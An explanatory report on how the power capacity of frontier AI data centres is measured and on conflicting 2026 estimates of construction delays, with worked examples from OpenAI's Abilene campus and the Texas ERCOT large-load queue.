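# Announced and energised power for frontier AI training clusters, and what the gap means for AI scaling

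## What do the megawatt figures for an AI data centre measure?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses the specialised computers on which companies train and run AI models. Owners and the press give its size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that one gigawatt would serve around a million American homes. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose public database of large sites provides much of what outsiders know about them. Power became the usual measure of size because it limits how many chips of a given kind a site can run. The *frontier campuses*, the few largest AI sites in operation or under construction at a given date, have reached about a gigawatt each, and developers plan campuses of two or three gigawatts.

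A gigawatt figure in a press release normally describes the finished campus. It covers every building the developer intends to put up, including the chillers, lights and transformers as well as the computers. Epoch AI estimates that a site at full load needs 2.44 watts in total for each watt that goes into a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI calculation). A finished 1,000 MW campus at full load therefore delivers about 410 MW to its GPUs.

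### From cleared land to working chips

To start a campus, a developer buys or leases a site and asks the utility or grid operator to connect a load of a certain size. The request joins the *large-load queue*, the list of large customers' connection requests that the utility or operator has yet to serve. The headline number, which often comes out around this time, is the *announced capacity*, the power the developer says the campus will have when every planned phase is finished. *Contracted capacity* is the power a company has secured by contract, whether or not it can draw any of it yet. A company can hold a signed agreement for 500 MW before it has built anything on the site.

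Air-quality permits provide another figure, the total capacity of a site's backup generators. Data centres keep diesel generators for outages, and because these pollute, the developer normally needs a permit that lists their number and size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that designers often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity is a fair guide to the power the developer is planning for. It is becoming a less reliable guide at the largest AI sites, because more of them have far less backup capacity than peak power.

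The shell, the substation (which brings high-voltage power down to a level the site can use) and the cooling equipment come next. The substation and the cooling plant each have a capacity rating that limits what the site could use. That limit can be far above the capacity in operation, as it was at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme that involves OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated record of the site, by late July 2026 a 1 GW substation looked complete next to an older one of 200 MW, but only four of the eight buildings were running, with 412 MW of computing equipment.

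*Energised capacity is* the power available to equipment on site now, through a live and approved connection. It may come from the grid or from *on-site generation*, meaning power plants on the customer's side of the utility meter (also called behind-the-meter generation). Abilene has both. Once the power is connected, engineers commission the building by testing its electrical and cooling systems, and the chip owner installs racks of servers and starts using them. A building can therefore be fully energised but mostly idle for some weeks or months. Epoch AI's figure for operational power at Abilene refers to the later stage, when chips are installed and ready to use, so it can be lower than the energised capacity.

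In practice the stages overlap. Land clearing for Abilene's first two buildings began at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, when the first building had its chillers but the interior work was not due to finish until September. Epoch AI dates full operation of that building to about 26 September 2025, and of the second to about 24 December. Crusoe announced on 30 September that the first phase, meaning both buildings, was live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* accepts the announcement and counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation. The satellite image from 26 September still shows trucks and construction equipment around the second building, which supports Epoch AI's date for it, so probably only part of the phase was live when Crusoe made its announcement.

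"Delivered" can refer to a completed building or to installed chips. Vantage, the developer of another Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has promised delivery of its first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the programme's American sites, notes that the tenant will get the completed building then, and that full operation will come later. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that 618 MW at Abilene, six buildings of eight, had been "delivered to the customer". Epoch AI reasonably infers that this means chips installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and doesn't run the buildings. The record lists all eight buildings as operational from 1 November 2026, but Oracle gave no date for the last two, so theirs is projected from how long an earlier building took.

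### Facility power, IT power and average draw

Even at the same stage, the power figures for two sites can measure different things. *IT power* is the power capacity of the computing equipment (servers, chips and networking). *Facility power* also includes cooling, conversion losses and the site's other uses. Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity is the *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness). Across the 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI puts IT power at 15.7 GW and facility power at 20.4 GW, a ratio of 1.3.

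Data centre operators normally quote an average PUE rather than a peak one. They divide the energy a facility consumes over a period by the energy its IT equipment consumes. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Dividing a 1,000 MW campus's power by 1.09 gives 917 MW for computing equipment, which is probably too high, because the cooling plant must cope with the hottest afternoon of the year, when it needs more power than an annual average shows. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies that build for themselves, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

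The 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI averaged 1.44 from an industry survey and 1.35 from an analyst firm, and the survey figure is an ordinary average PUE. Data from Abilene provide a partial check. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building there, and Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building gives a ratio of 1.43. But Epoch AI chose 147 MW from six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW, some of which came from its own models.

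The two units are easy to mix up because companies in the same programme use both. Vantage describes Shackelford County as 1.4 GW, meaning IT power. Epoch AI converts this to about 2 GW of facility power, allowing for Texan summers and a cooling system that uses more electricity to save water. Its survey lists another Stargate site, in Saline Township, Michigan, at 1.4 GW of facility power. The Texan campus is therefore over 40% larger, although both are listed at 1.4 GW.

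*Average draw* is the power a site consumes over time, and it is lower than any of the capacities described so far. Epoch AI says that consumption typically averages 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or is down for maintenance. A complete 1,000 MW campus with a full load of customers might average 700 MW at the meter in normal operation. Capacity is sometimes reported as draw. Epoch AI, for example, describes the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing 1,037 MW" in its summary, but that figure is the campus's IT power capacity.

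### A 1,000 MW campus converted to chips

Take a notional campus that its developer has announced at 1,000 MW of facility power. Dividing by peak PUE gives 714 MW of IT power at 1.4, or 833 MW at 1.2. Epoch AI's formula for the number of chips is then:

chips = IT power / (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 combines two overheads. A server uses 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. Switches and management machines outside the servers add a further 14%. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in these sites, lists a maximum of 1,400 W for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its GB300 racks. Each GPU therefore needs 2,436 W of IT power, so 714 MW is enough for about 293,000 GPUs.

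Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert again, into *H100-equivalents*, the number of NVIDIA H100s (an older GPU) that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI measures performance in 8-bit operations per second and uses a figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for the H100. Blackwell Ultra performs 5 × 10¹⁵, so each chip counts as 2.53 H100s.

| | Peak PUE 1.4 | Peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
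| IT power | 714 MW | 833 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 293,000 | 342,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 741,000 | 864,000 |

The choice of PUE alone changes the answer by 17%, and misreading the data sheet would double it. NVIDIA advertises 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. This figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use this mode, so the figure has to be halved.

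The factor of 1.74 can again be tested at Abilene, because Crusoe disclosed both the chips and the power. Each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, the model before Ultra, with a maximum of 1,200 W apiece. Multiplying their combined power by 1.74 gives 104 MW, against the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. The match is close, but Epoch AI derived the factor from the rack that houses these chips, so it may differ for others. For Blackwell Ultra, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis gives an all-in figure of 2.12 kW per chip, or 1.51 times the chip's own power. If that covers the same equipment, 714 MW would support 337,000 GPUs instead of 293,000. For the older H100 servers, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses 1.82. The chip count could therefore be off by about 15% even when the IT power is known exactly, which it seldom is. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures, many of them worked out from the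 cooling equipment, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The chip generation matters more than any of this. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, and NVIDIA says that 100 MW will run 40,000 of them. At that rate, the notional one-gigawatt campus would hold 3.5 million H100-equivalents. NVIDIA does not specify whether the 100 MW is facility or IT power; if it is IT power, the campus would hold 2.5 million at a peak PUE of 1.4. Either figure is between three and five times the computing capacity of the same campus with Blackwell Ultra. H100-equivalents measure only 8-bit speed, which is the same for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, so they miss Ultra's gains, which are mostly in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. Because Ultra also draws more power per chip, filling the campus with it instead of Blackwell lowers the total H100-equivalents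 by about 14%.

Megawatts are a poor way to rank sites by computing capacity. In Epoch AI's database, Amazon's New Carlisle site has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% fewer H100-equivalents, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips.

### Gaps that come from the units

Suppose the notional campus has four equal phases, and the first is running on schedule at full load. The press release gives 1,000 MW, while a database of operating IT power would list 179 MW. Of the 821 MW difference, 750 MW belongs to phases that are not yet due, and 71 MW is cooling and losses in the open phase. None of it is late, so it would be a mistake to report that 82% of the promised power had failed to appear.

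Real campuses open in phases, and companies often leave the intermediate dates out of their announcements. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus to open in March 2026 and the whole campus to be running by September 2027. On that plan, the announced capacity would exceed the running capacity for a year and a half even if the project stayed on schedule. *Slip* is the delay between the date promised for some capacity and the date it is energised, and measuring it requires both dates for the same part of the campus.

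All of these confusions arose at Abilene in April 2026. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, which corresponds to the IT power of two buildings. That is about a tenth of the 2.1 GW to which OpenAI had once meant to expand the site, and a sixth of the 1.2 GW of facility power in the plan that remained in place. The like-for-like comparison is two buildings out of eight, or a quarter.

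Five days before Oracle's post, Epoch AI had published a figure of 0.6 GW operational, three times Oracle's. About 90 MW of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figure measures facility power and Oracle's measures IT power. The other 290 MW or so came from a disagreement about which buildings were running. Epoch AI had counted four, including two that looked finished from above, and has since moved the start date of those two to 23 May.

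## How much announced capacity is switched on, and how much is late?

About 6 to 9 GW of data centre capacity came online worldwide in 2025. Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence firm, counted nearly 6 GW, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026). Sightline tracks only sites above 50 MW that developers announced since the start of 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

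In February 2026 Sightline was tracking 190 GW of announced capacity, about thirty times what it had seen come online the year before. That ratio doesn't measure lateness, because only about 16 GW of the 190 GW was due in 2026. Calculating a delay rate requires a fixed list of projects whose promised dates have passed, and no public body keeps one. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* points out that the US government has a validated monthly record of new power plants going back to 2015, but nothing equivalent for data centres. Private firms make estimates instead, and most sell the data behind them. SynMax, for example, sells satellite tracking of construction sites.

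### Sightline's forecast for 2026

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published on 24 February, gives Sightline's main figures. The 190 GW covered 777 projects worldwide. About 140 projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of this was under construction. The other 11 GW or so showed no visible progress, although a large data centre typically takes 12–18 months to build. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to come online that year.

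Part of the reasoning was the record for 2025, but Sightline's figure for that year is reported in two ways. Wang writes that 26% of the *capacity* expected in 2025 slipped. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Wang, gives 26% as the share of 110 *projects*. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) also gives it as a share of projects, quoting Sightline, with another 10% having "quietly shifted" their dates. The two shares would match only if the late projects were of average size, so the figure is only precise enough to say that about a quarter slipped.

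The forecast for 2026 also fits poorly with the construction count. If 30–50% of the 16 GW were late, 8–11 GW would still arrive on time. Only 5 GW was under construction, so developers would have to start and finish another 3–6 GW in ten months. Sightline allowed for this only with "dramatic acceleration", Axios reported. A simpler explanation is that Sightline's count missed sites where work had already begun.

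Even with half of the 16 GW late, 2026 would beat 2025 by about a third, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track for a new record. Sightline had also counted only nine cancelled projects. Later coverage left out most of this. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the popular version of the story to a 1 April Bloomberg article that used Sightline's data in a report on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets were reporting that half of American data centres had been cancelled or delayed.

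Several later reports present the February forecast as if it were new, but they all rest on that one estimate. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from Currence, as Sightline has been called since June, with the same 777 projects, 190 GW and 5 GW. In October, *Tech companies need more data centers*, an article from the crane and rigging company ProLift, described the 16 GW as American capacity. The Sightline Climate (2026) press release says "global", and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Sightline's American total was roughly 12 GW.

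Currence sells its database to energy companies, developers, banks and investors. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, a letter announcing the company's new name, founders Zou and Taylor list Microsoft and the utility Southern Company among its users and write that roughly half of announced US capacity "will never get built". That claim is about projects that developers abandon in any future year, so the 2026 delays can't confirm or refute it.

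### The satellite estimate and the companies' denials

The Financial Times reported on 16 April that almost 40% of US data centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The estimate, from SynMax, counted sites due in 2026 that were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026).

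SynMax checks satellite images each week for cleared land and first structures. It estimates an earliest, a median and a latest completion date from how long earlier sites took to finish after those stages. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) compares these estimates with the promised date, which comes from companies' guidance to investors or from IIR Energy, a partner firm that tracks projects. One building, DC01, was promised for 30 June 2026. Its builders cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structures in March 2026, but the shell was still unfinished on 23 April. SynMax's median estimate for completion was April 2027, almost ten months after the promised date.

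SynMax forecasts when construction will be complete, not when the power will be on, so a finished building that is waiting for a substation would count as delivered. SynMax has begun flying thermal drones over some sites to check whether the power is on. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says companies announce dates years ahead and "then quietly shift them", so the size of a delay depends on whether the analyst measures it from the first date or the latest.

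The Financial Times report covered two of OpenAI's Texas campuses, in Shackelford County and Milam County. OpenAI replied that its building programme was on schedule. Oracle said the same about every data centre it was developing for OpenAI, and SB Energy said the same about the Milam campus. The disagreement may partly come from judging progress against different promises. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole 1.4 GW Shackelford campus, but the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building by then. SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic even for one building, so the different promises don't explain all of the disagreement.

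The share of projects running late also differs from the shortfall in a year's capacity. A site due in March that opens in August is late by SynMax's test but still adds to the total for 2026, so SynMax's estimates in gigawatts were below 40%. SynMax (2025) expected delays to just over 8 GW of the 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026. In January, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026) predicted that 2026 would fall at least 4 GW (18%) short of a 22.6 GW target. The investment bank Goldman Sachs was more pessimistic in May, when its *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) predicted that only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would come online on time.

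### Figures that do not measure delay

GlobalData, which maintains a database of construction projects, found that 526 of the 583 data centre projects announced in 2025 (90%) had yet to reach execution. Two of its analysts published the figure in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (3 June 2026), which also says that an AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. Projects announced in 2025 were between five and seventeen months old in June 2026, so most would still be in planning even without delays. The older projects are more worrying, as 387 announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not started construction either, but calculating rates would require the total number announced in those years, which is not available here.

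Jefferies compared the 8.9 GW of capacity that opened in 2025 with demand of 21.1 GW and called the difference a 12 GW deficit. This deficit measures unmet demand and would exist even if every project had opened on time.

*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) includes figures that look more like a delay rate. A table in the white paper divides delivered capacity by expected capacity in four markets, with results between 38% and 70%. The paper is by Oxford University's Smith School and Marex, a financial services group that trades energy and metals. Marex funded the research and employs Wolf.

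| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio | What the two figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, main markets | over 3,000 MW | 1,748.5 MW | 58% | Capacity under construction, against growth in total stock during 2024 |
| Europe, core cities | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Forecast for the whole of 2024, against its first nine months |
| Europe, second source | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | Apparently a forecast for 2025, against deliveries in 2024 |
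| Asia-Pacific | about 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | Average year in a projection to 2030, against 2024 alone |

None of the rows tracks the same projects from promised to delivered capacity. The North American row treats everything under construction as if it were due within the year. If delivery in the core European cities had continued at the same pace for the full year, it would have reached 325 MW, raising the ratio from 52% to 70%. The other European row seems to show only that analysts expected more in 2025 than developers had delivered in 2024.

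For Asia-Pacific, Ansar and colleagues use the property firm JLL's projection that capacity will grow from 32 GW to 57 GW by 2030, and spread the growth evenly over six years. If capacity instead grew at a constant rate of about 10% a year, the first year would add only 3.2 GW, and the ratio would be about 50%. The delivered figure also comes from another firm, Cushman & Wakefield, which may count different sites.

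The white paper cites Sightline for its statement that half of the projects due in 2026 may face delays, so it is not independent support for Sightline's forecast. The university's summary, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), presents that forecast as current fact.

The Moscow region, a much smaller market, has a cleaner count. The Russian consultancy NF Group found that developers had postponed 67% of the commercial capacity due there in 2026, as CNews' *NF Group* (2026) reported in October. Local conditions, including expensive finance and changes in regulation, make the rate a poor guide to America, but the count does show that late capacity reappears in later totals. About 80% of the just over 160 MW now listed for 2027 is carried over from 2026. Some of the projects on Sightline's list that missed 2025 also moved into its total for 2026,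 so a project that slips twice adds to the promised capacity of three different years.

### SemiAnalysis's objection to the denominator

Knuhtsen and colleagues published their rebuttal on 18 June. SemiAnalysis sells a site-by-site forecast to technology companies, energy firms and investors, so it competes with both Sightline and SynMax. Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that delays and cancellations happen, but they dispute the denominator, the capacity that Sightline treats as due in 2026.

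It argues that Sightline tracks only some of the data centres under development, probably the large ones that developers have announced publicly. Many of those belong to newcomers with little experience and no firm plans. A list weighted towards speculative projects will show a high delay rate even if the serious projects are on schedule.

Data City, a 5 GW campus announced by Energy Abundance, was meant to have 300 MW running in 2026. Satellite images show no work on the site, and the company's website has little beyond a contact button. Some public estimates wrongly list all 1.2 GW of the Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas, as due in 2026, when its developer announced only 50 MW for that year. The 50 MW will probably be late too, because construction of the shell had not begun by June, but counting the whole campus as late would overstate the late capacity by a factor of 24.

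The second objection is that Sightline's count of sites under construction is several times too low. Using satellite images, SemiAnalysis finds more than 5 GW under construction at sites that just two of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) are building for themselves. Third-party developers are building many more gigawatts. JLL's count is also much higher than Sightline's, at over 66 GW under construction in North America in the first half of 2026, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge* (2026). But Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026, while JLL's 66 GW includes sites that will open years later. SemiAnalysis does not say how much of the two hyperscalers' capacity was due in 2026, so its comparison may have the same flaw.

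SemiAnalysis also says that nearly all the capacity Sightline flagged as late was still at the announcement stage, and that no careful analyst would have expected it in 2026. SemiAnalysis's own model puts such speculative projects in 2028 or later, so its 2026 forecast doesn't change when one is cancelled. A project normally stops being speculative once the developer has at least two of three things: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis's year-end forecast for North America changed by about 1% for sites hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation (data centres that developers build and lease out).

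SemiAnalysis also argues that experienced operators are good at avoiding delays because they reserve transformers and switchgear well before construction starts and hold land in several places, so they can move a project when one county objects. Newer developers allow too little time. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In mid-December, roughly 25 MW was energised. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, four or five months late, and still considers that a very fast build.

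The argument about the denominator is convincing, and Sightline's own findings support it. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. Such companies make up much of the list. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg columnist who says first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline.

The stability of SemiAnalysis's forecast is much weaker evidence, because a forecast can stay the same for six months and be wrong throughout. As an example of its accuracy, SemiAnalysis says that it "successfully predicted" 1.7 GW of active power at the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026. But its prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, which is also a forecast. The article also calls rival estimates "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system assembled them from press releases. It offers no evidence that Sightline works this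 way, and Sightline's founders say that their AI system gathers sources and analysts then build models from them.

The two firms agree more than the rebuttal's title suggests, because SemiAnalysis also considers many announced dates unrealistic. It therefore leaves announced dates out of its forecast. A project that gets power in 2028, as SemiAnalysis expected, is still two years late if its press release promised 2026.

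### How 2026 was turning out

The closest thing to a test of these claims is SynMax's check on an old list. On 8 September 2025, IIR Energy's data showed 168 projects, with 11 GW between them, due online by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that arrived on time. Yet about 10 GW came online in total, because projects that joined the database after September contributed another 5.3 GW. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, so SynMax's total is approximate.)

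Half of the listed capacity was late, but the amount that came online was within about a tenth of the amount listed. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so most of the capacity that joined the list after September and opened by June must already have been under construction when the list was made. IIR's list had left it out, and SemiAnalysis suspects a similar omission in Sightline's.

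Many of the delays were also predictable. Twelve projects, totalling 2.2 GW, had promised dates earlier than the earliest finish SynMax thought possible, and all but one, a 30 MW site, missed them. However, SynMax was assessing its own predictions, using start dates that are usually accurate only to the quarter.

Property firms' figures for the first half of 2026 confirm that building was fast. CBRE counted 10.9 GW of capacity in the main US markets, with 1.4% of it vacant (Vincent, 2026). The CBRE series that Ansar and colleagues use stood at 6.9 GW at the end of 2024. If the list of markets has stayed the same, capacity has since grown by about 2.7 GW a year, roughly 50% faster than in 2024. JLL reports that North American customers took up 25 GW in the first half of 2026. That is far more than anyone saw come online, so it presumably includes leases on unfinished buildings.

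SynMax's test shows that about half of the capacity on a public list can miss its date even in a record year for the industry, and that a forecaster who excluded the doubtful projects from the start can leave the forecast almost unchanged. None of the counts supports the claim that half of the American data centres planned for 2026 have been cancelled.

The forecasts for the full year are harder to reconcile. In July, SynMax (2026) expected 14–16 GW of new US capacity in 2026, against the 21 GW that it attributes to both SemiAnalysis and IIR. It objected that the sites for about 2 GW of the 21 GW had not been cleared, and that several more gigawatts would have to finish before their median completion dates. SynMax checked only IIR's projects, and SemiAnalysis's list may differ. But developers opened 10 GW in just under ten months, up to the end of June. That is a rate of about 12 GW a year,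 which works out to about 6 GW for the first half of 2026. Reaching 14–16 GW would require another 8–10 GW in the second half, 1.3 to 1.7 times that pace, and reaching 21 GW would require another 15 GW, 2.5 times that pace.

Even SynMax's lower forecast is above the 12 GW that Sightline listed as due in the United States in 2026. Some of the gap could come from mixing IT power with facility power, which differ by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and some from Sightline's minimum size of 50 MW. If SynMax is right about 2026, SemiAnalysis was right to call Sightline's list too short, but SemiAnalysis's own forecast is at least 5 GW too high.

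## Why is more capacity announced than will be built?

Announcing a campus costs little and can attract the tenants, loans and tax breaks that a developer needs to build it. Asking a utility for power is also cheap, so developers ask for more than they will use, often in several places. In Texas, large customers had asked for 474 GW by June 2026, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid.

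### What developers gain

A developer rarely knows which site will get power first, so one that wants a single campus may request power at several sites and drop the slower ones later. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes this as routine and adds that many of the projects have no customer yet.

The largest cloud companies also hold spare sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that these companies often withdraw a proposal before the formal vote when local opposition grows, so a company that fully intends to build one data centre can abandon several proposals for it.

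Companies that already have money tend to keep quiet while they look for land, because a famous buyer can drive up the price. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, considered a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it, according to McEntush. Developers without a customer need publicity. In June 2025 APR Energy, a newcomer to the business, announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas whose first phase was due in early 2026. It was still looking for data centre developers, cloud companies and AI firms to join the project, so the announcement was partly an advertisement. A list compiled from press releases will tend to include too many developers in APR's position and too few of the secretive buyers.

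Announcing a large campus also helps a developer negotiate a tax break, because officials weigh the lost revenue against the jobs the campus is supposed to bring. Those job promises can be generous. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle representatives have said Abilene will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. A large announcement may also discourage rivals from seeking power from the same part of the grid, though this motive is hard to document.

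Listed companies also have an incentive to impress shareholders with large figures. Galaxy, a digital-asset company that develops data centres, advertises a pipeline of more than 5.7 GW of "potential power capacity". The Texas grid operator had approved 1.63 GW of this before it began its new group study of large loads. Another 2.6 GW is waiting for that study to determine how much the grid can supply. The rest is a further 1 GW request at a campus where Galaxy already has three, and a new site that might support 500 MW.

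IREN, another listed data centre company, quotes its Sweetwater campus in Texas at its finished size of 2 GW, but it is building 300 MW there, due in the last quarter of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *IREN Is Building Out Its AI Power Footprint*. IREN is stricter than Galaxy about further sites, which it says it will add to its announced portfolio only after signing their grid-connection agreements.

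### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Its large-load queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to McEntush. By 26 March 2026 the queue had reached about 410 GW, ERCOT's chief executive told state senators (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). In June it stood at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to a July presentation by ERCOT (2026). The record for demand on the grid had stood at 85.5 GW since August 2023. It rose to 91.3 GW on 22 July 2026, according to Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*.

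Most of these requests are at a very early stage. ERCOT's report for April 2026, as summarised in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, divides a total of 445.8 GW as follows:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No engineering studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
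| Approved to energise but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The engineering studies in the first row examine how a new load would affect the surrounding grid. Without them, ERCOT can't tell whether it could serve the site.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the 410 GW queue was phantom demand, meaning requests with no credible project behind them. That is 76%, close to the 72% that had no studies a month later. The groups differ, though, because a sound project that filed in March might still have had no study in April. SemiAnalysis seems to have subtracted the projects it considers genuine from the queue. It sells its list of projects as part of its product, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 99 GW would more than double demand on the Texas grid.

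Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", Kern reports.

ERCOT's forecasts suggest less genuine demand than SemiAnalysis's figure. In April, its preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 367.8 GW, including over 250 GW from large loads, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. By late July the expected peak had fallen to about 175 GW, Cobler reports. If the forecast for other demand has not changed, large loads would make up roughly 57 GW of the new total, which is about an eighth of the June queue but still nearly ten times what was energised in April.

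### The price of a place in the queue

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to discourage speculative requests. Applicants must prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept that the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency. Kern adds that they must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

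Some of these conditions do little to screen out speculative requests. A $100,000 fee on a 1,000 MW request comes to $100 per megawatt. The curtailment terms have no effect until the campus is running, so they matter more to a company that plans to operate a data centre than to one that is only holding a place in the queue. The duplicate rule, as Kern describes it, would not reveal a second request in another state.

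Knuhtsen and colleagues write that speculative filings began to slow once the law introduced a real filter. The queue's total growth slowed only slightly, from about 23 GW a month between the end of 2024 and late March 2026 to about 21 GW a month from then until June. These figures may understate the law's effect, because the commission did not publish its draft connection standards until March 2026, and many of the requests may have come in before developers faced the full cost.

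Those standards require a developer to put up much more money, with security set at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW campus. Most large loads had to provide this by 24 July 2026 to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study large loads as a group, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

Financial security of $50 million per gigawatt is a large sum for a speculator but a small part of the cost of building a campus. Cloudburst's 1.2 GW project in San Marcos, for example, will cost over $10 billion, and its security at this rate would be $60 million, less than 0.6% of the total.

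The draft refund terms could also keep doubtful projects in the queue. A developer that withdraws would have to pay the utility's costs and would get back only 20% of the remaining security, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The other 80% would go towards lowering other customers' costs. A developer would therefore recover little by withdrawing and may prefer to wait for a buyer. Legislators and companies have objected to the 20% limit, and the commission may raise it.

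AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, asked for a much larger commitment. Under terms that state regulators approved in July 2025, its large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio reported that data centre requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. More than half of the requested power had therefore come from developers who would not accept a long-term bill for it, though some of them may have taken real projects to states with easier terms.

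Dominion Energy, whose territory includes the data centre cluster in northern Virginia, told investors that it had about 47 GW of data centre capacity under some form of contract in September 2025. Dominion breaks this figure down by type of contract. Some customers have signed full service agreements, but others have only authorised engineering work on a substation, so the total also includes projects that may never be built.

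### The Texas pause and audit

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid and halted approvals until the audit was complete. ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energise (ERCOT, 2026). The order exempted approved sites already under construction, sites that generate all their own power, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

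Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the audit's two parts. The first collects information about water, electricity, tax incentives, ownership and effects on neighbours for computing sites of 25 MW or more. This information will be little help in judging whether a project has the money or customers to go ahead. In the second part, which is a better test for phantom demand, ERCOT checks the statements that developers of loads of 75 MW or more made to qualify for Batch Zero. It will remove a project if a statement was materially false or if the developer fails to answer in time. Its rules allow it to continue these checks until April 2027.

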